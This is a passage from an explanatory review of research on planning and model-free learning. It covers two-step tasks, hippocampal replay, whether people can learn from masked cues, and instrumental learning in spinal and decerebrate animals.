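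This explanation is less plausible for people and for the rats in the maze, because their four second-stage options changed independently and could not be reduced to two situations. Those are also the experiments that found a mixture of strategies. Experimenters could test the explanation in Miller's task by swapping the transitions, so that each choice usually led to the opposite port. A rat that was planning and noticed the swap would change its choices at once, whereas a rat relying on stored values for two hidden situations would have to relearn them.

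For people, the greater risk is that researchers will mistake planning for model-free learning. Van Swieten and colleagues cite a 2020 article by Feher da Silva and Hare, who argue that this can happen and that people mainly plan in this task. Someone who has misunderstood the instructions may plan from a false belief about how the game works. For example, a person might believe that a rocket tends to return to wherever it last went. After winning on an unexpected planet, this person would take the same rocket again. The choice would look model-free even though it was planned. Researchers can reduce this problem with clearer instructions and by asking people afterwards how they thought the game worked.

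*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) examines fixed sequences of actions. Suppose a person presses left, reaches, by a rare transition, the planet that the other button usually leads to, then presses right and wins. If the win strengthens the whole left-right sequence, the person will start with left again, which looks like ordinary model-free learning. If it instead strengthens the familiar sequence that usually ends at that planet, the person will start with the other button, which looks like planning. The second press can help reveal a fixed sequence, because someone following one should often repeat that press even on a planet the sequence doesn't usually lead to. Miller's rats made no second choice, so their task rules out the simplest version of this explanation, although the rats could still have learned familiar routes between ports.

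The table of predictions also applies only to some versions of the task. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) shows that changing the task's structure can change the pattern each strategy should produce. Researchers therefore have to simulate both strategies on their own version of the task before interpreting their results.

Even a well-run experiment may fail to detect planning if it uses the original two-step task, because that task barely rewards planning. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found that planners earned no more than model-free learners in the task, and that people planned more when it earned them more reward. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025), a two-step task gave no evidence of planning in either patients with brain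 damage or healthy people. Yet patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, part of the frontal lobe, searched less deeply in the board game Four-in-a-Row, a difference in planning that the two-step task missed.

Van Swieten and colleagues describe a study by Friedel and colleagues in which people who responded more strongly to devaluation also planned more in the two-step task. This independent evidence makes it less likely that the task measures only misunderstandings or fixed sequences. Still, a score of 61% model-free indicates which model best describes a person's choices, not that 61% of those choices came from a separate system.

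### Hunger and the balance between strategies

Van Swieten and colleagues used the rocket game to test whether hunger changes how people choose. They tested 32 healthy volunteers twice, about a week apart, once after 14 hours without food and once after a full meal. The volunteers earned a penny per point.

The researchers scored model-free control as how often people repeated a choice after a reward minus how often they repeated it without one. Hunger raised this score with an effect size of 0.44, meaning the average change was a little less than half of its standard deviation across people. The score for planning hardly changed, with an effect size of 0.05. In the researchers' fitted model, hunger also increased the learning rates for first choices but did not significantly change the weight given to planning.

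These results suggest that hunger can affect learning about rewards unrelated to food, since money would not have made the volunteers less hungry. In that respect, they resemble the evidence that hungry worms learn faster. But the study was small, and the evidence that planning stayed the same is weaker than the evidence that model-free control rose. The 95% confidence interval is −0.08 to 0.10 for the change in planning and 0.02 to 0.19 for the change in model-free control. These ranges overlap, so hunger may have had a modest effect on planning that the study could not detect.

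Van Swieten and colleagues acknowledge that hungry people may have paid less attention to the instructions, which could make their choices look more model-free. They argue that any general bias in the task would affect both sessions equally because the same people took part in each. This does not solve the problem if hunger made people more likely to misunderstand the game.

Hungry volunteers also earned about seven more points, which the researchers interpret as a benefit of model-free control. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with their observation that in theory a planner, a model-free learner and someone choosing at random would all earn about the same. Hunger may have improved the volunteers' choices between aliens, or the difference may be due to luck. A replication could use a version of the task in which planning earns more points, and check before each session that the volunteers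 understand where the rockets go.

### Brain activity that runs ahead of the animal

An animal's choices can be consistent with planning without showing when or how it plans. Recordings from the hippocampus offer more direct clues, because many cells there fire mainly when a rat is in a particular place. Researchers can record many of these cells together and estimate which place their activity represents, even when the rat is somewhere else.

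For example, suppose a cell fires ten times a second when a rat is in the left arm of a maze and once a second when it is in the right arm. In a tenth of a second, we would expect an average of one spike if the activity represents the left arm and 0.1 if it represents the right. If the cell fires twice in that time, the activity is about 41 times as likely to represent the left arm as the right, assuming that spikes occur randomly at those rates and that both arms were equally likely beforehand. Researchers combine this evidence from many cells. When the represented position moves along a path ahead of a stationary rat, they call it look-ahead activity or forward replay. When it moves back along the path the rat has just taken, they call it reverse replay.

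Look-ahead activity often occurs when a rat pauses at a junction and looks back and forth between the paths. Hasz and Redish found that these pauses were most common early in a session. At the first junction, rats paused less as they kept repeating the same choices. At the second, pauses did not decline with repetition, but they became more common after an unexpected transition. We would expect this pattern if rats deliberate when their usual routine no longer fits. But a rat might also hesitate because it is uncertain, without working out where each path leads.

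A rat's brain can clearly replay a route that the rat has not chosen. Therapy Toronto's *Study suggests coordinated brain activation supports spatial learning and decision-making* describes rats that learned to choose paths using a memory-based rule. Forward replay covered all their possible next paths, and reverse replay covered all their possible previous ones. The rats' behavior was more closely related to replay that the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex produced together. The hippocampus may therefore supply the options while other regions help select one.

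The two-step task allows a more exact comparison. Venditto, Miller and colleagues recorded from the dorsal hippocampus of four rats doing Miller's task (*Planning in the Hippocampus*, 2024). Many cells fired differently at the same port depending on which choice had led there, so the researchers could estimate which choice the activity represented between trials.

When a reward followed a common transition, brain activity leaned towards the choice the rat had just made, and when it followed a rare transition, activity leaned towards the other choice. Without a reward, both patterns reversed. The activity matched all four predictions for a planner before the rat made its next choice.

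In the second after the rat reached the outcome port, neural activity mostly represented the later part of the trial. In the second before the next trial, it mostly represented the earlier part, where the rat would have to choose. The same preference for one choice appeared at both times. Venditto and colleagues suggest that the rat links the outcome to the right choice soon after seeing it, and retrieves that link when ready to choose again.

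This fits the orbitofrontal results, in which silencing the region had an effect when the rat saw the outcome but not when it chose. Together, the findings suggest that rats may do much of their planning just after an outcome, much as replay algorithms update stored values between trips. At the next choice, the rat might only need to look up the answer. However, we would see the same recordings if another region had already made the decision and the hippocampus merely received a copy.

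To show that the activity guides the choice, experimenters would have to change the activity without changing what the animal knows about the reward. For example, they could interrupt activity only when it favoured the other choice after a rare reward. If that activity causes the rat to switch, interrupting it should make the rat repeat its last choice, but interrupting the same amount of activity at other moments should not. Stronger evidence would be if triggering activity for one option made the rat choose that option when its outcome was good but avoid it when its outcome was bad. If the rat chose the option regardless of its outcome, it might be following a signal to move without evaluating the outcome.

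### Silencing the hippocampus

There is some causal evidence. PsyPost reports that researchers supported by the US National Institutes of Health found that replay in awake rats was critical for learning and making informed choices. But this could be because replay helps rats remember where they have just been, which many maze tasks require, rather than compare possible futures.

Meyer-Mueller, Jacob and colleagues, in *Dorsal, but not ventral, hippocampal inactivation alters deliberation in rats*, used muscimol to silence either the dorsal or the ventral hippocampus. Only silencing the dorsal part changed how rats paused and looked around at a junction. This links the dorsal hippocampus to a behaviour that often accompanies look-ahead activity, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the rats' planning changed.

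Evidence from people is less direct. Vikbladh and colleagues (2019), in *Hippocampal Contributions to Model-Based Planning and Spatial Memory*, gave the two-step task and a place-memory test to patients with hippocampal damage and to healthy people. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* (2020) explains that healthy people who planned more also relied more on the boundaries of a space to remember locations, and that intelligence did not account for this. The relationship was much weaker in the patients, which suggests that planning and memory for places normally depend on some of the same hippocampal mechanisms. However, surgeons had removed the front part of one temporal lobe in each patient, so the patients had also lost tissue outside the hippocampus.

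*Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports the strongest contrary result. Rats repeatedly travelled from changing locations to a fixed home location. Earlier recordings had suggested that forward replay helped rats find the way home, so the researchers expected that silencing the hippocampus would badly disrupt these journeys. But when they infused muscimol into the dorsal hippocampus of 28 rats to silence it, the paths home did not become substantially longer. The rats had often not taken those exact paths before, so they were not just repeating a practised series of turns.

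A dissertation by Kim may help explain why. Kim silenced the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus that connects the prefrontal cortex with the hippocampus. Animals still reached their goal normally in an open arena but did worse when a wall blocked the straight path. In a familiar maze, animals with a silenced hippocampus could still recognise the goal but took longer, more winding routes to it.

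An animal in an open space can head straight for a remembered place, even from a new starting point. If a wall is in the way, it has to work out a route that may at first lead away from the goal. The hippocampus may be needed to work out that route but not to remember where home is. This would reconcile Kim's results with the 2023 experiment. It also fits the two-step task, in which the best next choice is sometimes not the one that just led to water.

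The muscimol experiments silenced the hippocampus throughout a test, so they cannot show when a rat needs it. Silencing it briefly at the outcome port in some trials and just before the next choice in others would show whether the rat plans when it sees the result or when it has to act. Miller and colleagues have used this method in the orbitofrontal cortex.

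## Human experiments: can people learn from cues they do not see?

Unlike rats, people can say what they saw. Researchers can therefore hide a cue from a person, check that the person did not see it, and test whether the person still learns what it predicts.

The idea that rewards can teach us unconsciously is almost a century old. Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008), in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, note that it was first based on how rewards and punishments change the behaviour of species that supposedly lack awareness. Whether those species lack awareness is disputed, so experiments on people are a better test.

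### Hiding a cue and checking that it is hidden

To mask a picture used as a cue, experimenters flash it between two patterned images. The second pattern replaces the picture before viewers can see it clearly. If the flash is brief or faint enough, viewers report seeing only the patterns.

Researchers use two standards to decide whether a viewer was unaware of the cue. The stricter standard is that the viewer does no better than chance when trying to tell the cues apart. The looser one is that the viewer reports guessing, even if the guesses are right more often than chance.

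The chance standard can miss real awareness when the test is short. In a test with 120 two-choice questions, a person needs at least 71 correct answers, or 59%, for an ordinary significance test to rule out guessing. Someone who can tell the cues apart with a true accuracy of 55% will fall short of that about four times in five, and will count as unaware.

*Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* (Vicente-Conesa, Giménez-Fernández and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in research on attention, where people learn to ignore the part of a screen in which a distracting shape usually appears. Earlier experiments had tested an average of 23 people, too few to detect modest awareness. Excluding everyone who passes the awareness test does not solve the problem, because scores depend partly on luck and some people who were aware will fail.

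Reported guessing is a flawed measure of awareness because people set their own standard for what counts as a guess. Experimenters tell them to report some confidence even if they have only a hunch, but cannot check whether everyone does.

### Winning money from unseen symbols

Pessiglione and colleagues reported the best-known evidence that people can learn from masked cues. Twenty people each played three rounds of 120 trials in a brain scanner. In each trial, an abstract symbol appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two patterns. The person then chose either a safe response, which neither won nor lost money, or a risky one. In each round, the risky response won £1 after one symbol, lost £1 after another and had no effect after a third. People saw whether they had won or lost, but they had never seen the symbols. The experimenters encouraged them to follow their intuition.

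By the end, people responded correctly on 63% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They won £7.50 on average, whereas guessing would have earned nothing. When the experimenters later showed them the symbols without masks, the participants liked the winning symbols more than the losing ones, although nobody recognised any of them.

Many later experiments measure learning with a score called d′ ("d-prime"):

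d′ = z(share of winning symbols on which the person takes the risk) − z(share of losing symbols on which the person takes the risk)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0. Someone who takes the risk on 63% of winning trials and 37% of losing trials scores 0.33 − (−0.33), or 0.66. Someone who takes it on 80% of both kinds of trial scores 0, because a general willingness to take risks does not show learning.

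In the scans, activity in the ventral striatum matched what would be expected from a model-free learner. Over repeated trials, the response to winning symbols rose and the response to losing ones fell. When the result appeared, activity followed the reward prediction error. Other researchers had found the same pattern with visible cues. The pattern does not show that the learning was unconscious, because the striatum would presumably respond the same way if people had learned from occasional glimpses of the symbols.

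Pessiglione and colleagues tested whether people could glimpse the masked symbols by showing two in a row and asking whether they differed. People were right 48% of the time on average, and none did significantly better than chance. The researchers had already dropped two other people who scored above chance, could describe parts of the symbols and had won unusually large sums.

The awareness test was less sensitive to glimpses than the game. Suppose a person glimpses each symbol a quarter of the time. In the game, if they respond correctly whenever they glimpse the symbol and guess otherwise, they will be right on about 63% of trials. In the awareness test, they have to glimpse both symbols to know whether they differ, which happens one time in 16, so their expected score is about 53%. The best evidence against the idea that glimpses explain the learning is that nobody recognised the symbols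 afterwards, though a person might learn from a fragment of a symbol without recognising the whole.

Pessiglione and colleagues also checked whether people with better awareness scores won more money. The correlation was 0.26, which was not significant. With 20 people, a correlation would have needed to be about 0.44 to reach significance, so this check could have missed a moderate relationship.

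### Learning that depended on attention

In *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015) repeated the result with a different kind of mask. An arrow pointing left or right appeared for 10 milliseconds, and 30 milliseconds later a shape that fitted around its outline masked it. Accepting a gamble won money after one arrow direction and lost money after the other. The 21 people in the analysis accepted about 65% of winning gambles and 40% of losing ones, for a d′ of 0.45. Thirteen of them individually scored above chance.

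In a second experiment, an oval flashed on the opposite side of the screen just before the arrow and drew people's attention away from it. Learning disappeared, with an average d′ of −0.02 and only 2 of 22 people scoring above chance.

Mastropasqua and Turatto concluded that this kind of learning needs attention but not awareness. If they are right, attending to a place on the screen is different from consciously seeing what appears there. But the oval may have made the mask more effective, so that participants processed less information about the arrow. They think this is unlikely, because earlier work found that attention changes the strength of such masks only when the mask appears after a longer delay, but they say they cannot rule it out.

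The experimenters had also shown participants both arrows beforehand, so a hint of a point on one side would have been enough to tell the arrows apart. The awareness test could have missed slight awareness because it had 100 trials, compared with 360 in the learning task.

### Failures to repeat the result

If unseen cues can teach people what to do, some learning should remain when visibility falls to zero. Reber, Samimizad and Mormann (2018) tested this in *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning*, using pictures of everyday objects. They added random specks to make the pictures harder to see, adjusting the amount for each person and picture. Their 29 participants learned at four levels of visibility, from clear to almost invisible.

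Learning declined with visibility, even though the lower levels had larger stakes and more trials than the clear pictures did. At the second level, people took the risk on 87% of winning trials and 27% of losing ones. At the third, they took it on 67% and 36%. At the lowest level, they took it on 50% and 41%, which was not a significant difference.

Even at the lowest level, people identified the pictures slightly better than chance. The researchers therefore fitted a line for each person relating learning to picture identification, and extended it to the point where identification would be at chance. The average predicted d′ for learning there was −0.09, with a margin of error of about ±0.4. This rules out learning as strong as in the 2008 experiment, but not a much weaker effect. The rounds also always went from clear to faint, so people may have kept straining to see the pictures instead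 of following their intuition.

Reber and colleagues suggest that the 2008 result may have come from an awareness test with too few trials. The game had 360 trials and the awareness test had 120, which made learning easier to detect than awareness. The 2008 researchers also used a more lenient statistical test for learning than for awareness. Reber and colleagues used 192 trials to test learning and 192 to test awareness.

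The most direct challenge is a replication of the 2008 experiment. In *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2020) committed to following the original design, and a journal accepted their plan before they had results. The results were published in 2023. FORRT's *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the replication as a failure, with "evidence for absence of unconscious learning".

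Skora and various colleagues use Bayes factors to distinguish evidence that people did not learn from a mere failure to detect learning. Here, a Bayes factor is the probability of the results if people learned by roughly an expected amount, divided by the probability of the same results if people learned nothing. By convention, a value above 3 supports learning, a value below a third supports no learning, and anything in between is inconclusive. The Bayes factor depends on how much learning the researchers expect.

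Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, reported evidence from two experiments that people did not learn from cues they did not see. The first experiment used masked symbols and money. In the second, they showed a flashing pattern to one eye, which suppressed awareness of a picture shown to the other. This let the cue, the response and the reward overlap in time. The reward was also one that people find appealing in itself, like food or drink, instead of money, but people still did not learn. Therefore, neither the delay between an unseen cue and its result nor the use of money can be the only reason for the failures to learn.

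People might have learned something that their choices did not reveal. Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, looked for signs of this in heart rate, because the heart normally slows more after a loss than after a win when people can learn from the result. They first shortened the display time for each person until the person reported guessing five times in a row. During the game, people said after every choice whether the symbol was symmetrical and whether they had any confidence in that answer. The researchers counted a trial as aware if the answer was both correct and confident.

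Among the 27 people in the main analysis, the average d′ on unaware trials was 0.07. The Bayes factor was 0.27, which means the results were nearly four times as likely if people had learned nothing as if they had learned something. On aware trials, the interval between heartbeats lengthened by about 23 milliseconds more after losses than after wins. On unaware trials, the difference was about 1 millisecond, with a Bayes factor of 0.16.

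The heart-rate result is hard to interpret because people did not clearly learn on the aware trials either. Their average d′ was −0.08, and the Bayes factor of 0.95 was inconclusive. Heart rate may respond more to a loss when people have seen a cue they could base their choice on, whether or not they have learned what it predicts.

### Known responses fail too

A hidden cue might be able to trigger a response that a person already knows, even if it cannot teach a new one. Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024) tested this in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding* with 38 volunteers, and excluded about a third of them for seeing too many of the masked symbols. People learned to press a key for one symbol and hold back for another. They won a token for a correct choice and lost one for a wrong choice, whether they pressed or held back.

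People learned almost perfectly with visible symbols, reaching a d′ of 2.90. When the researchers then masked the same symbols, d′ fell to −0.26. The Bayes factor of 0.08 means that the results were about 12 times as likely if people could not use the masked symbols at all as if they could. People also showed no learning with other symbols that were masked from the start (d′ of 0.03, Bayes factor of 0.06).

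In the last phase with these other symbols, people repeated a winning choice on the next trial about 60% of the time, although the sequence was random and repeating did not help. Pessiglione and colleagues had suggested that such deliberate strategies might interfere with unconscious learning. Choices people made for other reasons could therefore have hidden a weak influence from the masked symbols.

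A habit should be less vulnerable to this problem, since a situation triggers it directly. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, trained people on four symbols, each of which always led to one of two ice creams. In some blocks, taking a Solero won a point and taking a Cornetto lost one. In others, the values were reversed. Each block used only two of the symbols, so for each ice cream the correct response was always to take one symbol and pass on the other. People had 600 milliseconds to press a key to take the ice cream or do nothing to pass. After 400 trials, they were about 99% correct.

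The researchers then mixed all four symbols together and announced which ice cream now counted. If it was Solero, people still had to take one Solero symbol and pass on one Cornetto symbol, as they had in training. But they now had to take the other Solero symbol, which they had learned to pass on, and pass on the other Cornetto symbol, which they had learned to take. The results no longer appeared on the screen, so people could not relearn the responses during the test.

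Each person took this test with visible symbols and with masked ones. Of the 100 people recruited, 75 remained in the analysis. The researchers had excluded 18 for seeing the masked symbols too often, five for rarely taking anything and two for not meeting the entry conditions. They also removed individual masked trials on which people identified the symbol's symmetry correctly and with any confidence. The average accuracy was:

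| Symbol during the test | Correct response | Visible | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still wanted | Take | 86% | 46% |
| Newly wanted | Take | 54% | 44% |
| Still unwanted | Pass | 86% | 56% |
| Newly unwanted | Pass | 67% | 56% |

With visible symbols, people's old responses lowered their accuracy by 32 percentage points when they had to take a symbol they were used to passing on, and by about 20 points when they had to pass on one they were used to taking.

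When the symbols were masked, people were slightly more accurate on both kinds of pass trial, but only because they passed more often whatever the symbol. Comparing trials with the same correct response removes this bias. In these comparisons, training changed accuracy by about two points on take trials and less than one on pass trials, with Bayes factors of 0.27 and 0.19. People did not follow the new instructions either, so the masked symbols triggered neither the habit nor the goal-directed response.

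This is good evidence that masked symbols do not trigger habits as strongly as visible ones. It is weaker evidence that they have no effect, because the Bayes factors were calculated using an expected difference of about 12 points, taken from an earlier experiment with visible symbols. A masked symbol might well have a smaller effect, and these data are consistent with an effect of a few points.

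The result also does not mean that people carry out habits consciously. Höhmann and colleagues suggest that a person may have to see the cue even if the response then follows without deliberation. During training with plainly visible symbols, people increasingly agreed that they responded automatically or before they realised it.

### Were the hidden cues too weak?

Masking a picture removes awareness of it and also reduces how much information about it reaches the rest of the brain. If a masked symbol has no effect, the reason may be that the person was not conscious of it, or that the remaining signal was too weak.

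Höhmann and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that the signal was so weak. Their masked symbols were faint but stayed on screen for nearly 150 milliseconds on average, about three times as long as the longest display in the 2008 experiment. The symbols were also close to the limit of visibility, since people saw them on 19% of trials. In other experiments, people have learned simple associations under similar masking.

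*Unconscious Conditioning*, by Greenwald and De Houwer, reports one such association. Strings of four consonants appeared just before familiar words, and each string was consistently paired with one of two word categories. People became more accurate at rapidly sorting the words, even though most could not see the strings. But they only had to respond to a visible word that followed almost immediately, whereas people in the masked-symbol experiments had to choose an action from the hidden cue alone.

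Masked cues can affect actions too. Skora and colleagues cite experiments in which a masked stop signal slowed or cancelled a response, though those experiments mixed masked signals with visible ones, and people were already about to respond. Mason and Lavery also describe masked pictures of money that changed how hard people gripped a handle, in a task the experimenters had explained to them. But a masked signal strong enough to adjust a planned response might still be too weak to select one.

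Removing the aware trials adds to the difficulty. Even when the display time is constant, a symbol registers more strongly in the brain on some trials than on others, and people probably see it on the trials with stronger signals. Excluding these trials leaves those with the weakest signals. The results from Reber and colleagues raise a similar doubt, because learning fell steadily as visibility decreased, which would happen if learning depended on signal strength.

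Neither the 2024 experiment nor the one by Höhmann and colleagues included a measure that could show whether the masked symbols had registered at all. The monkey experiment by Ben-Haim and colleagues did, since even the briefest square drew the monkeys' attention. A similar check with trained symbols could test whether a masked symbol helps people recognise the same symbol a moment later. If the masked symbol helped recognition but still failed to trigger the trained response, a weak signal would be a much less convincing explanation for that failure.

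Current evidence suggests that people cannot learn or select rewarded actions from masked symbols to any useful extent. The registered replication is strong evidence for this, and Reber and colleagues independently reached a similar result with another method. It is still unclear whether people fail because they are not conscious of the symbols or simply because the signal is too weak. Several of these papers have titles that their data do not fully support.

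### Noticing the rule

A person can see a cue clearly without knowing what it predicts. The best-known test of whether this happens is the Iowa gambling task, in which people draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay more per card but have such large penalties that they lose money in the long run. The other two pay less per card but make money overall.

In 1997, Bechara and colleagues paused the game after 20 cards, and then after every 10, to ask people what they understood about it. People began to favour the good decks, and to sweat more when considering a risky one, before they could explain which decks were good or risky. Bechara and colleagues took this as evidence that unconscious signals guide choices before conscious knowledge develops.

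Maia and McClelland replied in 2004 that the questions had been too general to reveal what people knew. They asked about each deck in detail and found that people who chose well could usually say which decks were better. If people already know that a deck is bad, their sweating may result from that knowledge rather than unconsciously guide their choices.

This reply removes much of the original evidence for learning without awareness of the rule. It does not prove that awareness is necessary, because people might develop a preference first and then notice it. Detailed questions could also prompt people to compare decks they would otherwise have chosen by feel.

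There is some evidence for that kind of choice. Höhmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw the cues clearly and learned to choose the rewarded ones. They were not explicitly aware of the rule, but they had a conscious sense of which option was right. People with certain kinds of amnesia can also learn responses in tasks that they cannot describe afterwards.

Other results suggest that people need to know the rule. When Greenwald and De Houwer made their consonant strings clearly visible and allowed more time before the word, only people who had noticed the pairing learned it. Hogarth, Dickinson and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Contingency knowledge is necessary for learned motivated behaviour in humans* for attention to cues, drug-seeking and emotional state, all of which matter in addiction. They trained these responses with an avoidance task instead of drugs.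 The disagreement may be partly about what counts as knowing a rule, because a person with a correct hunch is aware of something but not of the rule itself.

### The wins and losses were visible

Experimenters who tested whether people could learn to choose from hidden cues still showed them the results. Höhmann and colleagues showed no results during their masked test, but people had seen them throughout training. In the gambling task, people saw every payment and penalty. These experiments therefore test awareness of cues or rules, not whether a person must feel hunger, notice that food is reinforcing an action, or consciously judge the result to be good. The 2021 experiment with a more basic reward came closest to an animal working for food, but there too the experimenters hid the picture, not the reward.

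Hiding the reward is possible in principle. *How Does Awareness Modulate Goal-Directed and Stimulus-Driven Shifts of Attention* describes an experiment that flashed coins worth five Swiss francs or five centimes for 16 milliseconds behind a mask. During learning, everyone reported seeing only the mask. In a later check, people detected 59% of the masked coins. The researchers treated this as chance performance because it was not significantly above 50%.

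But people reported a coin on 59% of trials that had one and on only about 17% of trials that did not, which suggests that many could detect the coins once they knew to look for them. The experiment measured how much the cues that had come with coins later slowed people's responses, and did not test whether an unseen coin made them repeat an action.

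## Learning after spinal or brain injury

Besides showing masked pictures to subjects with intact brains, researchers can study learning in animals that have lost part of the nervous system. If an animal can still learn in some way after losing the parts it needs for conscious experience, that kind of learning does not require conscious experience.

Mason and Lavery base their argument about pain in fish on cases like these. They gathered responses from plants and single-celled organisms, spinal cords cut off from the brain, mammals and birds without a forebrain, and people who were asleep, anaesthetised or unaware of a stimulus. They assume that none of these has the relevant experience.

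### What the argument assumes

The assumption about spinal cords is that an animal with a brain needs that brain for experience. Mason and Lavery point out that damage to the nervous system outside the brain does not impair people's consciousness, which suggests that the brain can support experience without the spinal cord. This doesn't prove that a severed cord feels nothing, because nobody could get a report from one, but there is no good reason to think it feels anything.

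Mason and Lavery's assumption that mammals and birds need the cerebrum to feel anything is more controversial. Decerebrating a rat removes the cerebral cortex, the grey matter beneath it, the hippocampus, the thalamus and the hypothalamus. It leaves the brainstem and cerebellum, although surgeons sometimes remove part of the upper brainstem too. Scientists generally consider it unnecessary to anaesthetise a decerebrate animal for further surgery, but they do require an anaesthetic for decorticate animals, which have lost only the cortex.

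Björn Merker rejected the usual view that consciousness requires a cortex in his 2007 article *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*. If he is right, a decorticate rat may have experiences, and a decerebrate one might too if enough of its brainstem remains.

Mason and Lavery acknowledge a different problem with evidence from unaware people. A sleeping person still has a brain that normally supports consciousness. An animal that is never conscious may be unable to do what that brain can do during sleep.

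### Spinal rats that keep a leg raised

*Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* (Grau, Huie and colleagues, 2012) reviews experiments on rats whose spinal cords had been cut, disconnecting their hind legs from the brain. Each rat rested in a tube with its hind legs hanging down. When one leg dropped, an electrode on the paw touched salt water, completing a circuit that shocked a leg muscle and made the leg bend. Over half an hour, the rats held the leg up for longer and longer.

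Each of these rats had a partner that received the same shocks at the same times, regardless of where its own leg was. The partners did not learn to keep their legs up. Learning therefore depended on the timing of each shock relative to the leg's position.

Earlier researchers had also found a difference between trained rats and their partners, but Church and Lerner objected that it could arise without learning. For example, two mechanical legs might jerk upwards when shocked and then sink at varying speeds. The first leg triggers a shock to both as soon as it touches the water, so it never stays there long. The second leg may sink sooner and then stay in the water until the first one falls. The first leg would therefore spend less time in the water, although neither had learned anything.

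Grau and colleagues answered this objection by measuring how long the leg stayed up after each lift. For each minute of training, they calculated:

average time raised = (60 − seconds in the water) / (number of lifts + 1)

If a leg spends 4 seconds in the water and lifts 55 times, its lifts last 1 second on average. If it later spends half a second in the water and lifts 6 times, the average is 8.5 seconds. A leg that responded mechanically would not improve this way. It would also lift more often than its partner, which would shorten its average. The trained rats' averages rose, while their partners' did not. But with very strong shocks, the trained rats did respond mechanically, as the objection predicted.

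When the researchers later tested all the rats with shocks that depended on leg position, the trained rats learned somewhat faster than rats new to the procedure. The trained rats' former partners failed to learn, even though they lifted their legs more often than any other group. In other experiments, six minutes of uncontrollable shocks prevented this learning for up to 48 hours, and shocks to the tail worked as well as shocks to the leg.

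To find out what the rats were learning from, the researchers changed the timing of the shock. Starting it a tenth of a second late disrupted learning, but ending it a tenth of a second late had no effect. The rats were therefore learning from the start of the shock when the leg dropped, rather than from the relief when the leg rose, so in behavioural terms the shock was a punishment for lowering the leg.

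Grau and colleagues suggest that the process may resemble Pavlovian learning. As the leg nears a certain position, it sends signals just before a shock comes, and after enough pairings those signals alone make the leg bend. The leg then sinks more slowly and stays up longer. On this account, the spinal cord does not need to store a value for each action or represent its outcome.

### Spinal circuits for learning and recall

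Newer experiments in mice have identified some of the neurons involved. According to Medical Xpress's *Scientists discover groups of spinal cord neurons* (2024), Aya Takeoka and colleagues used a similar procedure and saw learning within ten minutes. The next day they swapped the roles of the trained mice and their partners. The trained mice still kept their legs up, although their leg position no longer controlled the shocks.

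The researchers then tested six types of genetically altered mice, each with a different set of spinal neurons disabled. Mice did not learn if they lacked working neurons towards the back of the cord, particularly those that express the gene Ptf1a. Silencing these neurons did not affect behaviour when the roles were swapped the next day. Recall depended instead on neurons nearer the front of the cord that express the gene En1. When the researchers silenced these neurons the day after training, the legs behaved as if they had never been trained. Exciting them made the legs return to the learned position 80% faster.

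The Ptf1a neurons lie on the side of the cord where sensory signals enter. The finding therefore fits Grau and colleagues' proposal that much of this learning happens where the cord processes sensation rather than where it controls movement.

Grau and colleagues say that their rats perceived no pain, because the surgery had cut the fibres that carry pain signals to the brain. The experiment therefore does not support Medical Xpress's description of the spinal cord as associating leg position with "an unpleasant feeling".

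These experiments also didn't involve food or need. *Metaplasticity and behavior*, a later review from Grau's group, describes animals with intact spinal cords that received food for strengthening a stretch reflex. After long training, the stronger reflex persisted after surgeons cut the cord. But the brain had detected the connection between the reflex and the food, and the cord only stored the result. The evidence that a cord can learn without the brain comes from experiments that used shocks.

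### What animals do without a forebrain

Decerebrate animals are more like the hungry rat at the lever, because they can still taste and swallow. Mason and Lavery report that decerebrate rats take in more sugar solution when deprived of food than when full. Decerebration removes the hypothalamus, including its AgRP neurons, so hunger must have another way to increase eating. However, this result doesn't show whether decerebrate rats can learn.

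Decerebrate animals can also learn. A rat placed head-down on a slope normally turns to face uphill, but both normal and decerebrate rats learn to stop turning if it brings a shock to the tail. Decerebrate cats slowly learned that one tone came before a shock and another did not, and they adjusted when the experimenters reversed the tones.

The best evidence that animals without a forebrain can learn from food comes from pigeons. *Operant discrimination learning in detelencephalated pigeons (Columba livia)* (Cerutti and Ferrari, 1995) describes an experiment on 21 birds. Ten had lost the telencephalon, which includes the cerebral hemispheres, before any training, six had no surgery, and five had a sham operation. The researchers kept all the birds at 80% of their free-feeding weight and lit a key red or yellow. Pecking could bring food during only one of the colours. The injured birds learned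 to peck at different rates for the two colours, but they needed more sessions than the others. Cerutti, Diaz-Cintra and colleagues (2003) used a similar task, in which pecking brought food when the key was red and never when it was yellow.

These pigeons kept more of the brain than a decerebrate rat does, because removing the telencephalon does not remove the thalamus or hypothalamus. It is also unclear whether they were pecking to get food. Pigeons peck at food without training, and they may also peck at a light that predicts food, just as rats sniff and nibble a lever that predicts food. Experimenters could test this by withholding food whenever a bird pecked at the lit key. A bird pecking to get food should stop, while one attracted to the light might continue.

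### Adjusting a response or learning a new one

These animals bend a shocked leg, turn uphill or peck even without training. Grau and colleagues call learning of this kind instrumental, because it depends on what follows the response. They reserve "operant" for more flexible learning, in which an experimenter can choose almost any action and strengthen it with any of several rewards. Spinal learning does not qualify, because the shock that trains a rat to bend its leg cannot train it to straighten the leg, and other outcomes cannot replace the shock.

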